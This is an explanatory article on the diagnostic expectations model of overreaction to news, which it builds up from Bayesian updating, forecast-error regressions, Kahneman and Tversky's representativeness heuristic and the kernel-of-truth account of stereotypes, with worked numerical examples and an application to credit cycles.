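# Diagnostic expectations and representativeness as a model of overreaction to news

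## Rational updating, overreaction and underreaction

Diagnostic expectations is a model of how people form beliefs about the future. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2017), by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, bases the model on the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the early 1970s. In the model, people who receive news give too much weight to the outcomes it has made more likely. Their beliefs move in the right direction but too far, and later tend to move part of the way back. Economists have used the model to explain swings in credit, share prices and investment that seem too large for the news behind them.

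To say that a forecaster overreacted to news, we need a standard for how far she should have moved. Suppose she puts the chance of a recession in the coming year at 20%, then raises it to 60% after a poor employment report. The outcome won't show whether she moved too much, since a 60% forecast is compatible with either a recession or no recession. There are really only two ways to tell: work out how strong the report was as evidence, or collect many of her forecasts and look for a pattern in the errors.

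### What a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule answers the question about evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20% chance of recession is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data better than its negation does.

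Suppose reports this poor precede 60% of recessions and also appear in 20% of the years when no recession follows. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The odds of a recession therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The forecaster was right to become more worried, but her estimate of 60% was 17 percentage points too high. It corresponds to odds of 1.5, which would be correct if the report's likelihood ratio were 6.

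The same evidence moves people by different amounts depending on where they start. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes someone from 20% to 43%, from 50% to 75%, and from 90% only to 96%. The number of percentage points someone moves is therefore a poor guide to how strong they thought the evidence was.

An experimenter can fix the 60% and the 20%, but outside a laboratory nobody knows them. For an employment report or a political scandal they are matters of judgement, and a critic who accuses the forecaster of overreacting may just be using a different likelihood ratio. Most work on overreaction outside the laboratory therefore looks for patterns in forecasts and outcomes instead.

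### Why nobody can predict a rational forecaster's next revision

Overreaction and underreaction are measured against a rational benchmark, the forecast that makes correct use of all available information. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) explain in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* that later news can prove this forecast wrong, but it is right on average, and nothing the forecaster knew at the time predicts its errors.

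The recession example shows why. Before the report comes out, the forecaster can work out how it might change her forecast. The chance of a poor report is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%, and it should raise her forecast to 43%. The chance of a better report is 72%, and it should lower her forecast to 11%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20%, her current forecast. The possible rise of 23 points is larger than the possible fall of 9, but it is less likely, so the two balance. They must balance because if she expected her forecast to be 25% on average after the report, she would already have reason to forecast 25% today.

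The same holds over a long run of forecasts. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied fund managers who forecast UK inflation for one fixed date, month after month, for up to two years. Once the statistics office publishes the figure, the forecast and the outcome coincide. The error in any earlier forecast is therefore the sum of all the revisions still to come, and the argument runs backwards from there:

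- One month before the end, a single revision remains, and it equals the current error. A rational forecaster's errors are unpredictable, so this revision is too.
- Two months before the end, the error is the sum of the last two revisions. That sum is zero on average whatever happened earlier, and so is the final revision. The one before it must then be zero on average as well.
- The same subtraction works for every earlier month.

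A rational sequence of forecasts therefore looks, in their word, "spiky". If the forecasts move smoothly towards the outcome, each revision predicts the direction of the next, and the forecaster could have revised sooner. This is a demanding standard, and Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found the smooth pattern in fifty of fifty-one tests on economic and energy forecasts.

A *forecast revision* is the change in a forecast of one fixed target between two dates. Replacing a forecast for this year's growth with one for next year's is not a revision, because the target has changed. A *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. *News* is the change in the rational forecast from one date to the next. It excludes whatever people already expected, so even a very poor report contains no news if everybody saw it coming.

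*Overreaction* means revising a belief by more than the news warrants, so that later revisions tend to reverse part of the change. In the example, the news warranted a change of 23 points, but the forecaster moved by 40. *Underreaction* means revising a belief by less than the news warrants. If she had moved only to 30%, her later revisions would tend to be upward.

### The error-on-revision slope

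An outsider sees the forecaster's revisions but not the rational forecast, and so cannot observe the news directly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a way round this. They used the revision itself as a measure of the news that had arrived, and asked whether it predicted the error that followed. In a regression, that means fitting the line

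forecast error = a + s × forecast revision

to many forecasts, where s is the error-on-revision slope. For a rational forecaster it is zero, since she knows her own revision and nothing she knows should predict her error. If s is negative, outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast after she has revised upwards and to exceed it after she has revised downwards, which is overreaction. If s is positive, outcomes tend to lie further along in the direction she was already moving, which is underreaction.

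Here are four invented forecasts of a country's economic growth, in percent. Each year the forecaster starts at 2 and revises once.

| Year | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Revision | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | +3 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | +2 |

Multiplying each revision by its error and adding the results gives −6 + 1 + 1 − 6 = −10. The squared revisions add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Because the revisions and the errors both average zero, the slope is the first sum divided by the second, or −10/20 = −0.5. For each point by which this forecaster revised, she overshot by half a point on average.

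Taken alone, years B and C look like underreaction. In year B, for example, she raised her forecast by a point and growth came in higher still. The slope describes the whole set of forecasts, but four rows only illustrate the calculation, and a real test needs far more data.

The scale is also asymmetric. Someone who starts from a rational forecast and then moves twice as far as the news warrants will have a slope of −0.5 in the long run, while someone who moves half as far as warranted will have a slope of +1. The slopes differ in size because the regression divides by the forecaster's own revision, which is large in the first case and small in the second. A slope of −0.5 therefore doesn't indicate a reaction half as distorted as a slope of +1 does.

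Constant optimism doesn't affect the slope either. A forecaster can be much too optimistic every year and still react to news by the right amount. If the forecaster in the table added one point to every forecast, early and late, her revisions would stay the same and all her errors would fall by one, which would change the constant a but not the slope s.

Noise is a more serious problem because it can make the slope negative even when a forecaster's beliefs are perfectly rational. If she writes down 4 when she means 3, the slip adds one to her revision and subtracts one from her error. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, address this by regressing the error in a forecast for one date on the revision of a forecast for another, so that the same slip no longer affects both sides of the regression. They also point out that the average forecast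 across many forecasters can respond sluggishly, with a positive slope, even when every individual is rational, because each lacks information that the others have.

### A series that persists

So far the rational forecast has come from known probabilities or stayed out of sight. For many economic quantities a simple rule generates it. Let x be the distance of some quantity, say a growth rate, from its long-run average, and suppose that

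x today = b × x yesterday + a random shock

where b is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the shocks are zero on average and unpredictable. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive series. The fraction b measures persistence. With b near 1 a disturbance lasts a long time, and with b near 0 it is gone almost at once.

If b = 0.8 and today's value is 10, tomorrow's value will be 8 plus an unpredictable shock, so the rational forecast one step ahead is 8. Two steps ahead, it is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. In general, the rational forecast h steps ahead is today's value multiplied by b to the power h.

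Now suppose yesterday's value was 5. The rational forecast of today's value was then 4, and since the actual value is 10, the shock was 6. Yesterday's forecast of tomorrow's value was 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.2. Today's forecast of it is 8, a revision of 4.8, or 0.8 times the shock. For the day after tomorrow, the forecast goes from 2.56 to 6.4, a revision of 3.84, or 0.64 times the shock. Each revision is the news about that day's value. A rational forecaster incorporates into her forecast a share of the shock that depends on how persistent the series is and how far ahead she is looking. In the simplest version of the model, a diagnostic forecaster incorporates more than that.

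The rational forecaster already expects the series to fall from 10 to 8 to 6.4, so that fall is not a correction of overreaction. She would be overreacting if her forecast *for a given date* tended to come back down after she had raised it. Her forecast for the day after tomorrow is 6.4, and on average it will still be 6.4 tomorrow. A forecaster who had raised her forecast for that date to 9 would, on average, have to lower it by 2.6.

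### What a large revision or a wrong forecast leaves open

In this series a large shock justifies a large revision, so someone who raises a forecast from 3.2 to 8 overnight, as in the example, may be updating correctly.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a woman named Abigail whose probability of a Republican election win goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. Each change might be a sound response to what she had just learned, even though the sequence looks erratic. Even a jump from 5% to 100% can be rational, but a rational person can't make that jump more than 5% of the time, because then the initial 5% would have been too low.

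Their paper turns this into a test that doesn't require judging how informative any piece of news was. It measures *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and *uncertainty* as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In their example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50%, and then to either 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. Each happens half the time, so her expected movement is 3/16, the same as the fall in her uncertainty.

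Abigail's changes add up to about 0.21, and if the election result arrived next, the final step to certainty would bring the total to 0.40 or 0.52. A rational person with her starting uncertainty of 0.23 would move by 0.23 on average, so her total would be about twice as large. That suggests overreaction, but one path proves very little. Because movement is never negative, a quantity that averages 0.23 can exceed 4.55 at most one time in twenty. Abigail's total is far below this crude limit, though Augenblick and Rabin find tighter ones. Showing that she overreacts would require many such paths.

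A path of point forecasts for a quantity such as inflation cannot by itself show irrationality. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, there is some process under which a rational forecaster would very probably produce it. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are bizarre if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if it could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Judging whether a revision is large therefore requires some idea of how much the quantity can vary.

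The size of a revision can mislead us about whether someone overreacted or underreacted. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. Some of the largest revisions may therefore still be underreactions.

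Similarly, a wrong forecast is weak evidence of bias. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that a single shock just before the outcome can make every forecast of an event miss on the same side. Two years of monthly forecasts for one inflation figure may therefore amount to little more than one observation. They add that people who are rationally learning about a new inflation regime, such as the one that followed Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, could err in the same direction for a while. Distinguishing such learning from bias requires forecasts of many different events, ideally from periods when the economic regime was stable.

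## Representativeness and the kernel of truth in stereotypes

A negative error-on-revision slope shows that people overreact but doesn't explain why. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer took their explanation from Kahneman and Tversky, who had argued that people often judge how probable something is by how representative it seems. Kahneman and Tversky used "representative" for two properties, resemblance and diagnosticity, and the three economists built their model on diagnosticity.

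### Resemblance and diagnosticity

*What Comes to Mind* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) quotes Kahneman and Tversky's similarity-based definition from 1972, under which an event is representative if it resembles the population it comes from or reflects the main features of the process behind it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 68% of 105 Stanford undergraduates said that a weight of 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than a weight above 135 pounds, but 78% of another group said that more of the women weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125. A weight near the middle of the range seems typical even when the interval is so narrow that few people fall in it.

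The same article adds that a trait can be representative of a class because it is diagnostic, meaning that it is much more frequent in that class than in some relevant reference class. In one example, 65% of respondents said that being divorced more than four times is more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, although 83% of a separate group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced that often. Multiple divorce is rare among actresses, but people believe it is rarer still among other women.

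Resemblance easily explains Tversky and Kahneman's best-known result. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said that as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. When 88 other students ranked the descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last. People seem to have judged how probable each description was by how closely Linda resembled it.

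Clearer wording and training in statistics reduce the error, but much of it remains. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of 75 students rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered a $10 bet instead of asking about probability, 56% of 60 students bet on the wrong description. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Doctors made the same mistake about combinations of symptoms 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 had understood that a patient could have other symptoms as well.

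A positive medical test is a different sort of problem. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people, and a test detects 90% of the sick but also gives a positive result for 5% of the healthy. Of 1,000 people, 50 are sick and 45 of them test positive, along with about 48 of the 950 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 49% chance of being sick. Doctors tend to overestimate such chances, apparently because they give too little weight to how rare the disease is, an error called *base-rate neglect*. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, described people who predict whatever best fits their impression of a case, with little or no regard for prior probability.

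Resemblance is not much help here, because a test result doesn't look like a disease. Diagnosticity is more promising, because illness in the example is about 88 times as common among people who test positive (49%) as among those who test negative (0.6%).

Even so, researchers disagree about whether representativeness causes base-rate neglect at all. The review *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* treats the two as conceptually distinct. Gennaioli and Shleifer wrote in 2010 that their model could not directly reproduce the doctors' answers, and that Kahneman and Tversky had explained why representativeness was not directly responsible. The later papers on stereotypes and credit cycles, which use a changed version of the model, present the medical test as a standard case of representativeness.

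### What comes to mind first

Gennaioli and Shleifer describe a "local thinker", who judges a hypothesis by filling in missing details from memory. Her memory contains the true frequencies, but only a few scenarios come to mind, the most representative first, and she judges as if the others didn't exist.

They measure how representative a scenario is by the probability that the hypothesis is true given the scenario. This ranks scenarios in the same order as the likelihood ratio

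Pr(scenario | hypothesis) / Pr(scenario | hypothesis false)

because Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the same prior odds for every scenario. The later papers use the ratio directly.

Their main example is a blunder by George McGovern, who ordered a kosher hot dog and a glass of milk while seeking Jewish votes in New York in 1972. Kosher rules forbid combining the two. Gennaioli and Shleifer suppose that 95% of the candidates who would do this are unfamiliar with Jewish concerns, and that familiarity is only slightly more common among qualified candidates. A voter who used all this information would put the chance that McGovern was qualified at 45%. The local thinker pictures a qualified candidate as familiar with Jewish concerns and an unqualified one as unfamiliar with them. These combinations have probabilities of 2.4% and 52%. She compares only these two, leaving out qualified candidates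 who are unfamiliar with Jewish concerns, and so puts the chance at 0.024/(0.024 + 0.52), or about 4%.

The same mechanism explains the Linda problem. Suppose that among former college activists, two thirds of bank tellers and nine tenths of social workers are now feminists. Non-feminists are then more common among the tellers than among the social workers, so "bank teller" brings to mind a non-feminist, even though only a third of the ex-activist tellers fit that description. "Feminist bank teller" specifies feminism, so it brings to mind the other two thirds. The local thinker therefore judges "feminist bank teller" to be twice as likely as "bank teller".

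This version of the model cannot explain the error people make with the medical test, because the test leaves no gaps to fill in. "Sick, with a positive result" and "healthy, with a positive result" are both complete descriptions, so a local thinker who compares them gets the right answer. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) instead ask what people believe about the make-up of a group when they know which group it is. In the medical test, the group is people who test positive, and the types within it are "sick" and "healthy".

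### The weighting rule

Bordalo and colleagues assume that people overestimate the types that are most representative of a group. They consider several forms of this assumption, and the one that diagnostic expectations later adopted is

believed share = true share × (true share / share in the comparison case)^θ, rescaled so that all the believed shares add up to one.

The comparison case is the group that people judge the present one against. The exponent θ is the diagnosticity parameter. When θ is zero, people's beliefs match the true shares, and the larger it is, the more they exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

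In *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, Bordalo and colleagues illustrate representativeness with the hair colour of the Irish, using approximate figures for light and dark hair. With θ = 0.5, the exponent is a square root:

| Hair | Irish | World | Ratio | Root of ratio | Irish share × root | Believed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 23% |
| Light | 40% | 14% | 2.86 | 1.69 | 0.676 | 49% |
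| Dark | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.383 | 28% |

The numbers in the second-to-last column add up to about 1.38, and dividing each by that total gives the believed shares. Someone with this θ believes the share of redheads is more than twice its true value, but still thinks light hair is the most common. With θ = 1, the believed shares would be 41% red, 47% light and 12% dark, and with θ = 2 they would be 74%, 24% and 1%. As θ rises, the believed share of light hair first grows, because light hair is more common among the Irish than elsewhere, and then shrinks, because red hair is even more distinctive.

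Confusing the chance that an Irish person has red hair with the chance that a redhead is Irish doesn't explain why people overestimate the share of redheads in Ireland. Bordalo and colleagues point out that the Irish are a tiny part of the world's population, so very few redheads are Irish. Someone who mixed up the two probabilities would therefore *underestimate* that share.

The comparison group matters as much as θ. In an appendix, Bordalo and colleagues compare the Irish with the Scots, who have a similar share of redheads. The ratio for red hair is then about one, so the exaggeration disappears. A more likely stereotype of the Irish would be that they are Catholic, since the two peoples differ most in religion.

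For the medical test, the rule with θ = 0.5 raises the believed chance of illness after a positive result from 49% to 93% if the comparison group is the people who tested negative, and to 80% if it is everyone who took the test. After a negative result, the rule lowers the believed chance of illness from 0.6% to 0.04%, which is a large proportional drop but less than one percentage point.

A person who ignored the base rate completely would give a similar answer after a positive result, about 95%. The two accounts differ after a negative result. This person would then use only the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.10 in favour of health, and put the probability that the patient is healthy at about 90%. That probability was 95% before the test, so the negative result would make this person less confident that the patient is healthy, which can't happen under the weighting rule. Bordalo and colleagues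 find their own prediction more plausible, but say they know of no experiment that tests it.

The weighting rule cannot produce the conjunction fallacy, because it rescales one set of shares and the believed share of bank tellers always includes the feminist ones. The 2010 model can explain the Linda problem, but it doesn't explain the medical test, which the weighting rule does. Although the two versions share a definition of representativeness, an experiment that supports one doesn't automatically support the other.

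### When a real difference makes a poor prediction

If a group and its comparison case have identical make-ups, every ratio is one and the believed shares are correct. If the make-ups differ, the differences distort the beliefs. Bordalo and colleagues say that such beliefs contain a *kernel of truth*, a term from social psychology, meaning that they exaggerate a real difference rather than invent one.

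A stereotype can contain a kernel of truth and still lead to wrong guesses. Florida has a larger share of residents over 65 than the rest of the United States, and people think of Floridians as elderly. But the largest age group in the state is 19 to 44, and only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, so anyone who guessed that a random Floridian was over 65 would be wrong about five times out of six.

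The weighting rule also has trouble explaining the Florida example. If the share of over-65s elsewhere is 13%, a θ of 0.5 raises the believed share in Florida only from 17% to about 19%, and θ would have to be about 5 for the believed share to reach one half. To conclude from such a small difference that Floridians are elderly, people would have to exaggerate far more than in the hair example, or forget the less representative ages altogether. Bordalo and colleagues have a version of the model that includes such forgetting, where only the most representative types come to mind.

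Their appendix gives an example where the same comparison produces one fair stereotype and one poor one. In a 2012 Gallup poll, 58% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats said that God created humans in their present form. Only 5% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats said that humans evolved without God's involvement. The stereotype "Republicans are creationists" is true of most Republicans. The most distinctive belief among Democrats is evolution without God, which they hold at nearly four times the Republican rate, but about four in five Democrats don't hold it. When the types have the same order of frequency in two groups, as they nearly do here, the most common type can't be the most representative of both.

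### Changing the comparison and holding the group fixed

To test whether the comparison affects beliefs, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a group of 25 cartoon girls next to a group of 25 cartoon boys, all in coloured T-shirts. Participants had 15 seconds to look, long enough to notice a difference but not to memorise the numbers. They then answered unrelated questions and estimated how many of each colour they had seen, with a reward for accuracy.

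In the control condition, 13 girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green, and the boys' shirts were split the same way. In the treatment condition, the boys' green shirts were replaced with blue ones, so only girls wore green. (The colours swapped roles across participants.) The share of participants who wrongly picked the less frequent colour as the most common was 35% in the control condition and 46% in the treatment condition. There was one more purple shirt than shirts of the other colour, but on average participants thought they had seen 0.54 more in the control condition and 0.72 fewer in the treatment condition.

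The change in the boys' shirts halved the number of green shirts on the screen, so a simple tendency to remember common colours would have pushed the answers the other way. This is good evidence that a contrast with one group can distort beliefs about another, but not for the particular formula with θ. No boy wore green in the treatment condition, so the ratio for green was infinite. Any θ above zero would then imply that people remembered every girl as wearing green, but their actual errors were small.

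The other experiments were less consistent. In those using T-shirts and similar designs, the effect was in the predicted direction in five of six samples, and the pooled increase in errors was 9.3 percentage points across 741 participants. When the types had a natural order, as numbers do, the effect was in the predicted direction in only three of five samples. The pooled effect was again 9.3 points, but with 402 participants it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was stronger online than in the laboratory.

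A later study, *Seeing What is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023), supports the importance of contrast. Participants read new evidence about an individual as more typical of that person's group than it was. The bias disappeared when the experimenters prevented participants from contrasting the groups. This bias affects how people interpret evidence, whereas the T-shirt experiment concerns what they recall.

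### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

American political surveys allow a test outside the laboratory because they record both what people think and what others believe those people think. Bordalo and colleagues used two surveys. In one, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered questions on 45 moral issues. The other was the American National Election Survey, which had more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012. From it they took ten political issues that were asked about in several years.

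This gave 111 comparisons of the believed gap between the average liberal and the average conservative with the true gap. The believed gap was larger in 109 of them, by an average of 0.62 positions on scales of six or seven points. The comparisons are not independent, since 66 of them come from the same ten issues in different years.

Earlier researchers had already found exaggeration in both sources, so how it varied across questions is more informative. Respondents understated how much conservatives cared about whether someone had looked after the weak or vulnerable: the true average was 4.21, and the believed average was 3.15. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the true average was 2.99 and the believed average was 2.90. Conservatives' most distinctive answer about killing was also their most common, so there was little distortion, whereas their distinctive answers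 about caring for the weak were not the common ones.

A regression across all the issues gave similar results. For a given true conservative average, a liberal average one position further to the right was associated with a *believed* conservative average 0.58 positions further to the left. The corresponding effect for beliefs about liberals was 0.25. Accurate beliefs about conservatives would not shift with the liberal average, but beliefs that exaggerate the contrast between the groups would.

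The signs of these effects fit the model better than the sizes do. In the approximation that Bordalo and colleagues use, the believed average for a group should move more than one for one with the group's own true average, but the estimates were 0.96 for conservatives and 0.73 for liberals. People may also be giving middling answers on issues they know little about, which representativeness wouldn't explain.

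The election survey asked respondents where the Democratic and Republican parties stood, but Bordalo and colleagues compared the answers with the average views of people who called themselves liberal or conservative. A party's platform could be more extreme than those averages, so part of the apparent exaggeration could be correct. The moral questionnaire doesn't have this problem, because it asked about a typical liberal or conservative, and the exaggeration there was slightly larger, at 0.66 positions against 0.59 in the election survey.

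### How far the kernel of truth extends

Some stereotypes may have no factual basis, and the weighting rule can't generate these because it doesn't change beliefs when groups are the same. Bordalo and colleagues accept that a sociological tradition, which attributes stereotypes to prejudice or to powerful groups that benefit from false beliefs, may be right in some important cases. They object to it as a general account because many stereotypes are flattering or fairly accurate, and because stereotypes change. For example, Americans saw Jews as uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first.

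The kernel of truth also depends on the model's assumption that people have the true frequencies stored in memory and distort them only when they recall them. If someone's information comes from propaganda or sensational crime reports, the same mechanism will exaggerate a difference that doesn't exist. Gennaioli and Shleifer concede that what people know need not match the true frequencies, and leave the matter for later work. So the model can't really be used to argue that a stereotype must be partly true because people hold it.

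When two groups have the same average, the kernel of truth in a stereotype can be a real difference in spread. Suppose 20% of one group have low skills, 60% middling and 20% high, while in the comparison group the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. The extremes are twice as common in the first group. With θ = 0.5, the believed shares for that group become 26%, 48% and 26%. The believed average is correct, but people overestimate the spread. Bordalo and colleagues prove this for any symmetric case of this kind, and suggest that it may be why people see immigrants to the United States as either unskilled or very skilled.

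They prove that people exaggerate the difference between two groups' averages when the likelihood ratio rises or falls steadily along the scale. Without that condition, people's estimate of an average can move the wrong way. Suppose that in one school 10% of pupils score 0 on a test, 20% score 1 and 70% score 2, while in another the shares are 2%, 48% and 50%. The first school has the higher average, 1.60 against 1.48. But a score of 0 is five times as common there, and people exaggerate this real difference. With θ = 1, they would put the first school's average at only 1.31.

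Many studies have found that beliefs about race and gender are roughly accurate, for example on academic ability and income, though others have found that people exaggerate or understate the differences. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". If two groups differ and beliefs about them are accurate, θ must be close to zero or something else must be offsetting it. Understated differences are a bigger problem for the model, because in the simple case of two types no positive θ can produce them. Politics was therefore a favourable place to test the model, and the results there don't give us a value of θ to use elsewhere.

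### Representativeness as a measure of evidence

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, defined representativeness in almost the same way and concluded that it was sensible. They measured how well an observation exemplifies a process by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so a good example of a process is one that gives strong evidence for it.

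A fair coin produces five heads in a row with probability 1/32, the same as any particular mixed sequence of three heads and two tails. But a two-headed coin always produces five heads and never the mixed sequence. Tenenbaum and Griffiths also allow for a coin weighted towards heads. With the probabilities they assign to these alternatives, five heads scores −2.85 as an example of a fair coin and the mixed sequence scores 0.59. So people who say the mixed sequence is more representative are correctly identifying the better evidence of a fair coin.

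They then asked 278 Stanford undergraduates to rate how representative four sequences were of four kinds of coin. Their measure's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a model based on similarity and 0.87 for one based on the probability of the sequence alone. The lead over the similarity model is small, though that model had two more adjustable parameters.

Bordalo and colleagues accept the likelihood ratio but reply that Tenenbaum and Griffiths were explaining a different judgement. Tenenbaum and Griffiths asked participants how well an example fitted a category, and the ratio may be exactly the right answer to that question. People make an error when they let the ratio influence their estimate of how common or probable something is. Tenenbaum and Griffiths did not consider whether such beliefs would be distorted or would change with the comparison group.

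The weighting rule shows what goes wrong. A correct probability already takes the evidence into account, and the rule then multiplies it by a further factor that depends on the same evidence. When the comparison case is what someone believed before the evidence arrived, and there are two possible outcomes, the rule becomes

believed odds = odds before the evidence × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + θ)

With θ = 1, she updates as if she had received the same piece of evidence twice, from two independent sources.

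## How diagnostic expectations turn news into an exaggerated forecast

The weighting rule describes what people believe about one group when they contrast it with another. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, by Bordalo and colleagues, applies the rule to forecasts by replacing the two groups with two states of information. The forecaster compares the outlook after the news with what it would have been without the news. She then gives too much weight to outcomes that the news has made more likely, just as people overestimate the share of Irish people who have red hair.

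The comparison follows the medical test example, which contrasts a patient who tested positive with one who hasn't taken the test. As with stereotypes, the distortion arises in recall. The forecaster doesn't work out a rational forecast and then add something to it, although the result looks as if she did.

### From the weighting rule to a forecast

Suppose again that a series x keeps a fraction b of its value from one period to the next and receives a random shock each period, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance v. After this period's shock, the rational belief about next period's x is a bell curve centred on the rational forecast, m. Without the shock, the belief would have had the same width but been centred on the previous rational forecast of the same value, m₀. The news is the difference, m − m₀.

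The height of a bell curve at x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2v). The representativeness of an outcome x is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second:

exp(−(x − m)²/2v) / exp(−(x − m₀)²/2v) = constant × exp(x(m − m₀)/v)

The right-hand side is simple because the x² terms cancel. So after good news, higher outcomes are always more representative than lower ones. With v = 1 and news of 0.8, each one-unit increase in x multiplies representativeness by about 2.2.

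The weighting rule raises this ratio to the power θ and multiplies it by the rational curve. Leaving out constants, which the rescaling removes, the exponent becomes

−(x − m)²/2v + θx(m − m₀)/v = −(x − [m + θ(m − m₀)])²/2v + constant

This is another bell curve with the same width, and its centre has moved from m to m + θ(m − m₀). In words:

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × news

The formula holds for forecasts at any horizon, as long as "news" means the change in the rational forecast for that date. With θ = 0.5, people react to news 50% more than they should. Bordalo and colleagues later estimated an average θ of roughly this size from macroeconomic forecasts.

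The width stays the same only because the no-news case has the same uncertainty as the present. The forecaster's actual belief one period earlier was less certain, since this period's shock was still to come. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2024), in *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations*, use that earlier belief as the comparison case and find that doing so also distorts the width, usually making people overconfident. Bordalo and colleagues say they avoided this comparison because the mathematics is less tractable.

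### Reversal without bad news

Let b = 0.8 and θ = 0.5. The series starts at its long-run average of 0 and receives a shock of 1 in period 1. The table gives the forecasts for three later periods.

| Forecast for | Before the shock | Rational, in period 1 | Diagnostic, in period 1 | Diagnostic, in period 2, if there is no new shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | (outcome: 0.80) |
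| Period 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Period 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The series stands at 1 in period 1. The rational forecaster expects it to fall to 0.8 in period 2, but the diagnostic forecaster expects it to rise to 1.2. If no shock arrives in period 2, the series falls to 0.8, as the rational forecaster expected, so there is no news for θ to multiply. The diagnostic forecast for period 3 then drops from 0.96 to the rational 0.64, even though nothing bad has happened.

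This version of the model defines news relative to the previous rational forecast, not the forecaster's own. She might well regard 0.8 as bad news, since she expected 1.2.

Her revision of a forecast for a given date is always

(1 + θ) × this period's news − θ × last period's news about the same date

To keep her forecast for period 3 at 0.96, she would need another positive shock of 0.27, which amounts to good news worth about 0.21. If the next shock is positive but smaller, she still becomes less optimistic. With a shock of −0.25, her forecast would fall by 0.62, to 0.34, while the rational forecast would fall by 0.20. About half of the fall in her forecast would be the delayed correction of her earlier optimism.

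A slowdown in good news can therefore be enough to end a boom. In *Real Credit Cycles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) simulated an economy in which both firms and lenders have diagnostic expectations. Financial crises began in this economy when productivity growth slowed, even without bad shocks. To reproduce the American crisis of 2008, however, they used a modest fall in productivity, of about 1.5%, which diagnostic expectations amplified.

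An outsider can predict the reversal, but the forecaster can't. Bordalo and colleagues prove that she expects her future forecast to equal her present one. They also show that her forecast is rational on average, because news averages zero. She is too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. A forecaster who overestimated b would instead stay too optimistic for as long as the series remained above its average.

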